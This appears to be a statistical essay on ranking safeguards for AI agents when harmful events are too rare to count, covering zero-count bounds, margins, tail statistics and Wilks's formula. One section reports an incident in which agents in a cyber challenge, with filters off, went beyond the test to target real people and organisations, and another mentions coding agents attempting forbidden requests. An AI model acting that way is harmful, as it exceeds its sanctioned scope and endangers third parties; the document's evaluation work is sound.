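# Ranking safeguards for AI agents by their safety margins when harmful events are too rare to count

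## What zero observed incidents can and cannot show

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, spending money or steering a robot. People who deploy agents use safeguards to prevent harm, such as a filter on the agent's actions, a written rule, a human approval step or a change to the policy that the agent follows. To find out which of two safeguards works better, an evaluator usually runs the agent many times in simulation under each one and counts how often something goes wrong. But a decent safeguard makes harm rare, so the evaluator may see none under either safeguard and still have to choose between them.

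A run is one complete simulated episode of the agent. An incident is a run in which the harmful event occurs, and the evaluator must define that event before testing starts. A margin is a number that measures how far a run stayed from harm at its closest point. A positive margin means the run was safe, and a margin of zero or below means it was an incident. For a warehouse robot, the harmful event might be contact with a person, and the margin would be the shortest distance between the two during the run. For an agent that pays invoices under a spending cap, the margin could be the cap minus the largest sum the agent had committed at any time. A near miss is a run with a small positive margin, and the evaluator decides how small.

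### The highest incident rate that a clean record allows

Suppose that every run under a safeguard has the same probability p of ending in an incident, and that the runs do not influence one another. One run stays clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The evaluator picks a level of luck that is too much to believe in, by custom 5%, and solves for the p that would produce it:

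(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The zero-count bound is the highest incident probability p compatible, at 95% confidence, with n runs and no incident. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −ln(α)/n for an error level α, so 99% confidence in the same bound takes about 1.5 times as many runs.

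| Runs per safeguard, no incident | Zero-count bound | Rule of three | Chance that safeguards with true rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 both stay clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 97% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 4% |

Thirty clean runs are compatible with a safeguard that fails almost one time in ten. That rate is only an upper bound. The true rate may be just below it or a thousandth of it, and the record would look the same. Hanley and Lippman-Hand pointed out in 1983 that the absence of events in a sample does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

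Working backwards from the formula, an evaluator who will tolerate an incident rate of at most ε needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) consecutive clean runs, which is 299 for a tolerance of 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true rate of 1% passes a test for a tolerance of 0.5% only about once in 400 attempts, so the rule seldom accepts a bad safeguard. It also calculates that a process with a true rate of 0.5% passes the test for a 1% tolerance only 22% of the time, so the rule rejects most safeguards with that rate even though they are well within the tolerance.

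All of this assumes that the runs are independent. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, shows that without independence the probability of a clean record is still a product, but each factor is the chance that a run stays clean given that all the earlier runs did, and the overall incident rate no longer determines those factors. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that repeated answers from one language model may be correlated, through shared state or the servers that deliver them, in which case the usual intervals are too optimistic.

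When evaluators watch for several kinds of harm, each kind needs its own bound, and each bound adds to the chance that at least one is wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of error among the bounds. With ten kinds of harm, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 5.3. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* develops a less conservative correction that covers only the events missing from the sample.

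### Why counts cannot rank rare failures

The zero-count bound depends only on the number of runs. Two safeguards with 300 clean runs each get the same bound, even if one is ten times as dangerous as the other. The evaluator could keep running tests until incidents appear, but this is slow. If the true incident rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, there is a 72% chance that neither safeguard has an incident in 300 runs each.

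The standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions gives the cost of telling them apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, meaning that the test detects the difference in four cases out of five when the difference is real. The square bracket adds up the variance of a single run's outcome under each safeguard. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0001, and without rounding the two constants, the three pieces are 7.849, 0.001099 and 0.00000081, so

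n ≈ 7.849 × 0.001099 / 0.00000081 ≈ 10,649

or roughly 10,600 runs per safeguard and twice that for the comparison. If both rates were another ten times lower, the bill would be about ten times higher.

The formula approximates counts with a normal curve, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* cites a warning from emergency medicine that this approximation can fail when events are rare. In this example, the evaluator should expect about eleven incidents under the worse safeguard and one under the better, which are small enough counts to put the approximation in doubt. The resulting error is slight, since an exact test on the same number of runs has a power of about 79%.

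An evaluator who wants only a best guess needs fewer runs. With 3,000 runs of each safeguard, the worse one shows the higher count about 90% of the time. But the evaluator has no good way of knowing whether the counts are in the right order in a given case. A typical result would be three incidents against none, for which an exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. With 300 runs of each, the worse safeguard shows the higher count only about a quarter of the time, and nearly all the remaining cases are ties.

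Counting incidents works well when they are common. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 110 office tasks in which a harmless request leaves room for a harmful action, with five attempts at each task. The share of tasks with no violation on any attempt ranged from 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 72.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference large enough to see from the counts alone. Broadwater likewise found that models with similar scores on a few samples per prompt could show substantially different failure rates when the same prompts were repeated many times.

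Even when incidents are plentiful, two statistics can put the same candidates in opposite orders (a ranking reversal). Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe in all five runs on 23.6% of tasks, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek was safe in at least one run on 51.8% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for Gemini. Li and colleagues prefer the stricter measure, arguing that a single breach at work can do irreversible harm.

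### How recent agent evaluations treat their zeros

Network operators have started to let language-model agents reconfigure live equipment, where a careless change for one customer can cut off another. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compares the interfaces through which such an agent can act. These range from a raw command shell to structured service requests, which the software checks, applies and can roll back. The main safety outcome is whether a run damages any existing service. The number of runs is based on the rule of three, under which claiming a damage probability below 1% requires a few hundred runs without damage in each condition. The paper's benchmark for real deployment is far stricter, on the order of 1 in 100,000, and by the same rule would require some 300,000 runs without damage.

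The pilot they report is much smaller, with 20, 6 or 4 runs per interface depending on the task. No run damaged anything. The upper bounds on the damage rate are therefore 14%, 39% and 53%, so the interfaces could still differ greatly in how often they cause damage. On task success, the raw shell failed in all six runs and the structured request succeeded in all six. Six runs were enough to show this difference because neither success nor failure was rare.

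Bracciale and colleagues conclude that the choice of interface does not determine collateral damage. The zero count alone cannot support that conclusion, but the design of the test network does. The network keeps each customer's routes separate, so routes cannot leak from one customer to another even when their addresses overlap. I find no weakness in that argument for this network, but it means the zero reflects the network's design and is not evidence that the interfaces themselves are safe.

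One version of the command-line interface included a blocklist of destructive commands, but there was no damage for it to prevent on this network. An evaluator can learn little about a safeguard from a count of zero incidents when the test environment is the reason for the zero.

Aguilar Martín reports zeros more carefully in a study of code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to simulate an environment so that a planner can try out actions before taking them. The study treats every printed 0 as a "censored zero", meaning that the event did not occur in the sample and the result supports only an upper bound on its rate. That bound is 16% for 0 out of 20, 1.3% for 0 out of 300, and 0.19% for 0 out of 2,000. These bounds are slightly higher than those from the rule of three because they come from a two-sided interval, which in effect replaces the 3 with 3.84.

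One of those zero counts did not stay at zero in a larger sample. A simulated pendulum with a hard stop never touched the stop in 3,000 runs of random actions. Aguilar Martín increased the number of runs to 30,000 and found a contact rate of 0.07%. That is below the 0.1% upper bound from the smaller sample, and at the estimated rate, about one in eight sets of 3,000 runs would have no contacts.

The same pendulum shows a more serious limit of zero-count bounds. When a planner chose its actions using a model that left out the stop, it hit the stop in every episode. The bound from random actions was correct for random actions, but it did not predict the planner's behavior, because the planner headed for the region that random actions almost never reach. A zero-count bound applies only to the test conditions, and an agent that pursues a goal can create different ones.

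*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures 15 models on twelve metrics and computes safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability average because violations are a "tail phenomenon", and an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. This seems right, but the safety score still cannot rank two agents with clean records. Every agent without a violation gets a perfect score, and there are no severities to average.

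### Ten runs out of 122

A handful of incidents can be almost as hard to interpret as none. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's August *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in which an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.

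The comparison has to use runs rather than the counts of seventeen actions and two, because several actions can come from one run and the models did not get equal numbers of runs. The report gives the totals for the two named models and places both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions in a single run. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
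|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

An exact test of 9 in 43 against 1 in 35 gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left accounts and other material in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the nine runs probably amount to fewer than nine independent observations. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Mythos 5 may well be the worst of the seven in this respect, but the counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear to be.

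The runs are even weaker evidence in favour of the five models with no incident. Their 44 clean runs together are consistent with an incident rate of up to 6.6%, but pooling them makes sense only if all five models share one rate. If the runs were split evenly, each model would have about nine, and nine clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 28%, which is above the 21% observed for Mythos 5. The follow-up *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the evaluation in simulation. It found that the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5 and that other models across providers showed similar results.

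### What a yes-or-no outcome discards

An incident count records only whether each run had an incident. If the warehouse robot completes thirty clean runs under each of two safeguards, the counts are identical. Yet the robot may have passed within five centimetres of a person four times under one safeguard and never come closer than sixty centimetres under the other. Most people would pick the second safeguard because its margins are larger. The smallest margin over all the runs, or an average over the worst few, quantifies that difference.

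Agents that work in software leave similar traces. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether four coding agents respect boundaries, but because of a mistake in a script, many of the runs took place only behind a gate that blocked forbidden requests, so those runs could only record zero crossings. The logs still contained the blocked requests, which showed what the agents had tried to do. AISI similarly observed that in several cases during its own incident, the gap between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

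Margins can stand in for incidents if the same process produces both, so that the robot that eventually hits someone is the one that habitually passes too close. Clean runs then contain evidence about harm that has not happened yet, and far fewer than 10,600 of them might be enough to rank two safeguards. But a failure mode can be too rare to appear in the evaluation runs and leave no trace in their margins. For example, a model of the pendulum that omits the stop matches the real pendulum exactly until the moment of contact, so a margin based on the model's prediction error would have looked perfect in all 3,000 random runs. Whether margins contain information that incident counts lack therefore depends on how a particular agent fails, and an evaluator can check this only where someone has recorded both the margins and the incidents that followed.

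## Minimum and tail margins computed for two safeguards in thirty runs

In a constructed example, we know the true incident probabilities, so we can check the margins against them. This example again uses the invoice-paying agent with the spending cap, with margins in thousands of dollars. The margins follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 under safeguard A, and mean 8 and standard deviation 1.5 under safeguard B. The agent usually stays further below the cap under A, but its margins vary twice as much from run to run.

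A margin of zero is 3.33 standard deviations below the mean for A, which gives an incident probability of about 4.3 in 10,000. For B it is 5.33 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a probability of about 5 in 100 million. An incident is therefore roughly 9,000 times as likely with A as with B.

An evaluator with thirty runs of each safeguard will almost certainly see no incident under either, since even A, the riskier one, has a 98.7% chance of producing none. By the sample-size formula for comparing two proportions, telling them apart by counting incidents would take about 18,000 runs of each. Ranking them by average margin wrongly puts A first in more than 99.9% of evaluations, because the average describes typical runs, which are further from the cap under A.

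### Three summaries of the worst runs

An alternative is to look only at the worst runs. The n margins, sorted from lowest to highest, are M(1), M(2) and so on, so M(1) is the minimum margin.

Let F(m) be the probability that a single run has a margin of m or less. One run stays above m with probability 1 − F(m), and the minimum is above m only if every run is. For independent runs,

P(minimum > m) = (1 − F(m))^n

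When m = 0, the probability that every margin exceeds m is the probability of a clean record. When m = 3, that probability over thirty runs is 74% for A and 99% for B. The expected minimum of thirty normal margins is 3.9 for A and 4.9 for B, in each case 2.04 standard deviations below the mean. The minimum therefore tends to rank the two safeguards correctly.

The 5th percentile is the margin that 5% of runs fall below. To estimate it from thirty runs, the evaluator multiplies 0.05 by 30 and gets 1.5, which can be rounded down to the lowest run or up to the second-lowest. Statisticians do not agree on one definition of a sample percentile, and some definitions interpolate between two neighbouring runs (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024, *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*). The choice hardly matters in large samples, but in thirty runs of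 A the lowest margin averages 3.9 and the second-lowest 5.2, so two evaluators could report quite different 5th percentiles from the same data.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average margin of the runs below the percentile. It reflects how bad the worst runs are, whereas the percentile marks only where they begin. The estimator averages the lowest share of the sample and gives a run on the boundary a fractional weight. For a 5% CVaR from thirty runs, it is

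(M(1) + 0.5 × M(2)) / 1.5

This "tail average" rests on one and a half runs, with two-thirds of the weight on the lowest. It also overstates the safety margins on average. A's true 5% CVaR is 3.8, but the estimate averages 4.3. B's is 4.9, and the estimate averages 5.1. The error is larger for the safeguard with the more variable margins, so it narrows the gap the evaluator is trying to detect.

The ranking depends on how far into the tail the evaluator looks. The two safeguards have equal margins at about the 9th percentile, 1.33 standard deviations below their means. B ranks first at any lower percentile and A at any higher one. An evaluator who picked the 10th percentile would therefore rank them wrongly even with unlimited runs (6.2 for A, 6.1 for B). The 10% CVaR still gives the right order because it also includes the runs further into the tail, and CVaR remains correct until the share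 of runs averaged reaches about 22%.

### How often thirty runs give the right order

The table gives the true value of each statistic and the chance that an evaluation with thirty independent runs per safeguard ranks B first. For the minimum, the value given is the expected minimum over thirty runs. The chances for the two CVaRs are approximate.

| Statistic | A | B | Chance of putting B first |
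|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 10 | 8 | under 0.1% |
| 5th percentile, from the second-lowest run | 5.1 | 5.5 | 62% |
| 10% CVaR, from the three lowest runs | 4.7 | 5.4 | 67% |
| 5% CVaR | 3.8 | 4.9 | 72% |
| Minimum margin | 3.9 | 4.9 | 73% |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 3.3 | 5.3 | 99% |

The minimum ranks the two safeguards correctly about three times in four. That is better than a coin toss and far better than a tied count of harmful events, but an evaluator who relied on it would still choose the more dangerous safeguard the rest of the time. With 100 runs of each, the minimum is right about nine times in ten.

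The 10% CVaR does worse than the minimum here, even though averaging over more runs reduces the noise. A and B differ most at the far end of the tail, and each run added from further in shrinks the difference between them faster than it shrinks the noise. This result is specific to the example, where the safeguards differ in spread. If two safeguards had the same spread and differed only in their means, the plain average would be the best statistic.

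### What the normal shape buys

The last row of the table does much better because it uses all thirty runs. If margins are normally distributed, the incident probability depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero, so ranking safeguards by the mean divided by the standard deviation gives the same ranking as incident probability. The mean and standard deviation are both easy to estimate from thirty runs.

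Assuming that the margins are normally distributed also allows strong numerical claims. Suppose thirty runs of B give a sample mean of 8 and a sample standard deviation of 1.5. An evaluator who knows that the margins are normal can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 1 in 50,000. The zero-count bound from the same runs is 9.5%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumption, since none of the thirty observed margins is near zero.

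B's margins could have the same mean and standard deviation but follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is also symmetric and bell-shaped but has somewhat more weight in its tails. B's incident probability would then rise from 5 in 100 million to about 8 in 10,000, nearly twice A's, making B the more dangerous safeguard. The mean divided by the standard deviation would still usually rank B first. The minimum doesn't help either, because its median over thirty runs is 5.0 under both distributions.

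Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the probability of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million under a normal curve and about 1,000 times higher under a heavier-tailed curve fitted to the same data.

An evaluator could test whether the margins look normal, but thirty runs are often too few to distinguish a normal distribution from a t distribution. Mendizábal Sanz's more basic objection is that the usual tests assume the shape is right and reject it only on strong evidence, so a small sample tends to pass. Safety work should instead assume the shape is wrong until whoever wants to use it shows otherwise. I think this is right, and it means that evaluators can seldom claim the 99% in the table.

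### Unequal numbers of runs

The minimum margin can fall but never rise as runs accumulate. A's expected minimum is 3.9 after thirty runs and about 2.5 after 100, although the safeguard has not changed. If an evaluator tests two identical safeguards, one with thirty runs and the other with 100, the one with 100 runs has a 77% chance (100/130) of producing the lowest margin and therefore looking worse.

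The same bias can hide a real difference. B would need about 200 runs for its expected minimum to fall to the level A reaches in thirty. So if a team tested B for longer because they planned to deploy it, the two minima could easily be about equal despite the 9,000-fold difference in risk.

The evaluator can avoid this by fixing equal run counts in advance, or by randomly cutting the larger set to the size of the smaller one. Choosing which runs to drop after seeing the margins would bias the comparison again. Percentiles and CVaR are less sensitive to the number of runs than the minimum is, because they are defined on a fixed share of the runs. Their small-sample errors still change with n, however, so equal counts are the safer design.

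### Why resampling gives false error bars

An evaluator with only one set of thirty runs per safeguard will want an error bar on the minimum. The bootstrap is the standard tool for statistics whose uncertainty is hard to calculate directly. A program draws thirty runs at random from the thirty observed, putting each one back before the next draw, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this a few thousand times and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

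Resampling the thirty runs with replacement works well for an average but badly for a minimum. A single draw misses the lowest run with probability 29/30, so a whole resample misses it with probability (29/30)^30, or 36%. The other 64% of resamples contain the lowest run and therefore have the same minimum as the original set. In another 24%, the minimum is the second-lowest run. No resample can have a minimum below the observed one, although a fresh set of thirty runs would have a lower minimum half the time.

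More runs do not fix the problem, because the 64% falls only to 63% as n grows. *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* proves that the bootstrap fails when data are spread evenly up to an unknown limit and the largest observation is used to estimate that limit. The resampled distribution of the error does not approach the true distribution, however large the sample.

Statisticians have found partial remedies. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet study resamples smaller than the original sample, which can work where the ordinary bootstrap fails but lose some precision where it would have worked. Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, showed that resampling can give valid confidence intervals for the endpoint of a distribution in some situations, contrary to what an earlier example had suggested. But neither approach helps much with only thirty runs. For A, the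 minimum of a ten-run resample averages 5.4 instead of 3.9. Using that to estimate the minimum of thirty runs requires knowing how the tail continues, which the evaluator hoped not to have to assume.

The 5% CVaR has nearly the same defect, since most of its weight is on the lowest run. An evaluator with a larger budget can repeat the whole evaluation several times instead of resampling, to see how much the minimum varies.

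### Running both safeguards on the same seeds

Some of the noise in these comparisons comes from chance differences in the situations each safeguard faces. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and two simulations with the same seed draw the same random events. If the evaluator runs A and B on the same thirty seeds, the agent receives the same invoices under both. A difficult set of invoices then lowers both margins, so much of its effect cancels in the comparison.

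For a pair of runs, the variance of the difference between the margins is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the margins on the same seed. Without pairing, ρ is zero and the variance is 11.25. With a correlation of 0.8 it drops to 4.05, so thirty pairs estimate the average difference as precisely as about 83 unpaired runs of each safeguard would.

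Pairing also makes the minimum more likely to rank the safeguards correctly. If the correlation is perfect, each seed puts both safeguards the same number of standard deviations above or below their means. A then has the smaller margin on every seed that is more than 1.33 standard deviations worse than average, and the minimum gives the right order if at least one of the thirty seeds is that bad. The probability of getting the right order is therefore 1 − 0.909^30, or 94%, compared with 73% for independent runs. Real correlations should give a probability between these two.

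Pairing reduces noise but doesn't correct a badly chosen statistic. Ranking by average margin wrongly puts A first with or without pairing, and pairing only makes the evaluator more confident in that ranking.

Once the agent acts differently under the two safeguards, the simulation may use its random numbers in a different order, and from then on the two runs have little in common. Giving each source of randomness its own seed, such as one for the arrival of invoices and another for suppliers' replies, keeps the two runs more closely aligned. When the agent is a language model on someone else's server, the evaluator may be unable to fix the model's own randomness.

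### Wilks's bound and the number 59

The minimum can serve as a lower limit for a stated share of margins, with a stated confidence, without any assumption about the shape of their distribution. Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, wanted limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's output with a stated confidence. The mathematician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 that the sorted observations can serve as those limits. *WilksFormula*, Lemaitre and Iooss's manual page for a program that calculates the required number of runs, gives the original paper as *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits*.

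The argument for the minimum is short. Each run has a 5% chance of falling below the true 5th percentile, wherever that is. All n runs stay above it with probability 0.95^n. Otherwise at least one run falls below it, and the minimum is then below it too. The minimum is therefore a lower bound on the 5th percentile with confidence

1 − 0.95^n

This confidence is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59, so reaching 95% takes at least 59 runs. Thirty runs give only 79% confidence for the 5th percentile. To keep 95% confidence with thirty runs, the evaluator can instead bound a higher percentile, the 9.5th.

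The method has been used mainly in nuclear safety. Engineers simulate accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant and compare results, such as the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel, with legal limits. The distance to the limit is a margin in the sense used here, so the engineers' highest temperature corresponds to the smallest margin in this example. In an account written for Spain's nuclear regulator, Mendizábal Sanz describes how the rules changed. The American regulation of 1974 required deliberately pessimistic calculations. A 1989 revision allowed realistic simulations with an analysis of their uncertainty, provided the results met the limits with a "high level of probability", which the rule did not quantify. A regulatory guide set the level at 95% that same year but barely dealt with the extra uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations.

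Wilks's method deals with that uncertainty. The German company GRS brought it into reactor analysis, and Westinghouse replaced its earlier method for coolant accidents with one based on it. Regulators then began to ask for two explicit numbers, typically 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. The method was attractive partly because it needed fewer runs of the complex reactor codes than full random simulation, which needed too many to be practical, according to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

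The bound on the 5th percentile is loose. On average only one run in sixty falls below the minimum of 59 runs, so the bound is typically nearer the 2nd percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured the gap on a standard normal distribution, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. The Wilks estimate from 59 runs was 2.313, about 41% too high. For safeguard A, the same effect gives an expected bound of 3.1 when the true 5th percentile is 5.1. An evaluator can tighten the bound by using the second-lowest of 93 runs or the third-lowest of 124, which give the same 95% confidence and lie closer to the percentile on average.

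The bound also varies considerably from one evaluation to the next. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) drew 58 values from a skewed distribution, the largest of which was about 45. When they repeated this 1,000 times, the largest value exceeded the true 95th percentile of 27.7 in 949 of the repeats, almost exactly as the theory predicts. But the largest values ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, and 224 of them exceeded the original 45.

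I think Pál and Makai overstate the problem when they call this a "remarkable weakness" of the method, because the method is meant to bound a percentile, not to predict the worst result of the next 58 runs. Before any data exist, the second of two equal-sized samples has an even chance of containing the more extreme worst value. The instability does matter for ranking, because an evaluator who compares the Wilks bounds of two safeguards with equal numbers of runs is comparing their minima, with the noise described above.

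As an alternative, Pál and Makai propose calculating a confidence interval for the share of runs that stay within the limit. In their table, a system passes at the 95/95 level if at least 99 of 100 runs do so. This method counts incidents and ignores the margins, so it would not help rank two safeguards that had no incidents.

An agent can fail in more than one way. Suppose the invoice agent must stay under its cap and pay suppliers before a deadline. If each requirement holds in 95% of runs, as few as 90% of runs may meet both, because the failures may fall in different runs. The evaluator can handle this by putting the two margins on a common scale and taking the smaller one as the run's margin. The run then counts as safe only if it meets both requirements, and the bound from 59 runs applies to both requirements together.

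### A positive minimum and the zero-count bound

The minimum margin in thirty runs is a 95% lower bound on the 9.5th percentile, and 9.5% is also the zero-count bound for thirty clean runs, because both figures come from the same calculation. If the minimum is positive, Wilks's argument gives 95% confidence that at least 90.5% of all runs have margins above it, and therefore above zero. A clean record gives the same assurance. Mendizábal Sanz describes the standard confidence interval for a count as the "dual" of Wilks's method.

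Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, thirty runs with no incidents show only that the incident rate is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound is the same whether the minimum margin is 4.9 or 0.1. A minimum of 4.9 can't establish a rate below 5%, for example, because a fault could turn 5% of a safeguard's runs into incidents and leave the others unchanged. Thirty runs would miss this fault with probability 0.95^30, or 21%, and the margins would then look the same as without the fault. If such margins were always taken to prove a rate below 5%, the conclusion would be wrong in at least 21% of evaluations of the faulty safeguard, too often for 95% confidence. The same argument rules out any bound below 9.5%, the rate at which the chance of missing the fault falls to 5%.

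The evaluator can therefore use the size of the minimum to infer something about incidents only by assuming how the margins are distributed below the lowest one observed. Normality is a strong assumption. Fitting a tail, as road-safety researchers do to estimate crash rates from near misses, requires a weaker one.

### A fault that leaves no near misses

Suppose B has such a fault. In 1% of runs, an invoice arrives in a foreign currency, the safeguard misreads the amount, and the agent exceeds the cap. In the other 99%, B's margins are still normally distributed with mean 8 and standard deviation 1.5. The fault produces no near misses. B's true incident rate is now about 1%, roughly 23 times A's, so A is the safer choice.

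The probability that the fault appears in none of the thirty runs is 0.99^30, or 74%. When it doesn't appear, B's margins have the same distribution as without the fault, so every tail statistic in the table still tends to put B first, as often as before. The mean divided by the standard deviation does so 99% of the time. Across all evaluations, including those in which the fault appears, the minimum puts the wrong safeguard first about 54% of the time. The average margin, which gave the wrong order before, now gives the right one by accident.

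The ratio of mean margin to standard deviation can still rank the safeguards wrongly after an incident. Suppose B's fault occurs once in thirty runs and the agent ends up only just over the cap, with a margin close to zero. B's sample mean is then about 7.7 and its standard deviation about 2.1, for a ratio of 3.7. A's ratio is about 3.3, so an evaluator who ranked by this ratio alone would probably still pick B, even though only B has had an incident. By then the data visibly violate the assumption that margins are normally distributed, and the evaluator should drop the ratio.

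At a 1% incident rate, the evaluator needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The zero-count bound for thirty clean runs already allowed for that rate, and a large minimum margin was not a reason to lower the bound.

The result would be different if the fault also caused near misses. Suppose the safeguard made smaller currency errors in another 10% of runs, leaving the agent within $2,000 of the cap. Thirty runs would include at least one of these near misses 96% of the time, and the smallest margin would usually be lower than any seen under A. Ranking by the minimum would then put A first, and the evaluator would have a suspicious run to investigate before any incident occurred.

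## Robot programs: does the smallest margin predict later failures?

Robot programs offer a test of whether small margins warn of later failures outside a constructed example. In *MARGIN*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how close each program came to failing on 15 simulated practice scenes, then ran the same programs on new scenes and counted the failures. They also built an agent, also called MARGIN, that rewrites programs with small margins. Its results show how deliberately increasing the margin affects failures.

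The bad event in this study is a robot failing to complete its task, such as putting a mug on a plate. The simulation contains no people, so nobody can be hurt.

### A perfect score on 15 scenes

The programs come from a method described in *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes a program that locates objects in camera images, chooses a grasp and plans the arm's movements. The model runs the program on a few practice scenes, reads a log of each operation to find what went wrong, and revises it. The finished program then runs on scenes not used for practice.

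Duan and colleagues repeated this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 80 tabletop tasks, each with 15 practice scenes and 50 held-out scenes. The robot had at most 1,000 control steps per run. The tasks come from a benchmark designed to prevent models from succeeding by memorisation. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that robot models that succeeded over 90% of the time on the standard version of these tasks dropped to 0% when the objects, starting positions, instructions or surroundings changed.

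Of the 80 programs, 78 succeeded on all 15 practice scenes. The 80 programs failed in 73 of 4,000 held-out runs, and 53 of those failures came from the 78 with perfect practice scores. These 78 still failed less often than the other two, in 1.4% of held-out runs compared with 20%. But the zero-count bound for 15 clean runs is 18%, and the practice score can't rank the 78 programs because it is the same for all of them.

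A perfect score also prevents further improvement, because the method replaces a program only when a new version succeeds on more of the 15 practice scenes. In 69% of the study's 304 decisions about new versions, the existing program already had a perfect score.

Before the score reaches that ceiling, an evaluator can use fewer test runs without changing any decision. Duan and colleagues stop testing a new version once it has failed too often to beat the existing one. On a fixed list of 170 versions, this cut the number of runs from 2,550 to 1,186 and selected the same programs. Testing on only five scenes saved slightly fewer runs and rejected 20 real improvements.

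### The time left in the slowest successful run

The study measures margin as the share of the step budget left when the robot finishes. If a successful run on scene s takes T(s) steps, the program's minimum margin is

m = min over successful practice runs of (1 − T(s)/1,000)

A program whose slowest successful run took 600 steps has a margin of 0.4. The step counts are already in the logs, so computing the margin requires no extra runs. In the study's leading example, a program with a perfect practice score had only 10 steps left in its slowest run, a margin of 0.01. It failed on 5 of 30 new scenes, while another program that also had a perfect practice score but had finished with plenty of time to spare failed on none.

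The formula ignores failed runs, so it is unreliable for programs that have any. A program that fails on 14 scenes and completes the fifteenth in 100 steps would get a margin of 0.9. Duan and colleagues avoid this by using the margin only for programs with perfect practice scores.

In *PRM-as-a-Judge*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared robot policies on handing over a microphone. In successful runs, a policy called DP moved more efficiently than two rivals, π0 and RDT, but it completed the task in only 44% of runs, against 98% for π0 and 100% for RDT. Comparing only successful runs would hide this difference, so an evaluator comparing candidates with mixed records should give every failed run a margin of zero or below.

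### Did programs with small margins fail more often?

Duan and colleagues ran 72 of the perfect programs on 30 fresh scenes each. They measured how well the margins predicted failure using AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct warnings against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen program that failed had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen program that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

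The smallest margin over 15 runs predicted later failures with an AUC of 0.774 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.89). This means that if we pair a program that later failed with one that didn't, the failing program had the smaller margin about three times in four, even though a minimum over 15 runs is noisy.

Duan and colleagues also split the programs at a margin of 0.25. The 15 programs below that margin failed in 4.00% of fresh runs, compared with 1.35% for the other 57, a risk ratio of 2.97. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.03 to 7.85, so the true difference could be very small or very large. Treating all 2,160 runs as independent would narrow the interval to about 1.6 to 5.5, but they resampled whole tasks, which is the better choice because failures tend to cluster in particular programs.

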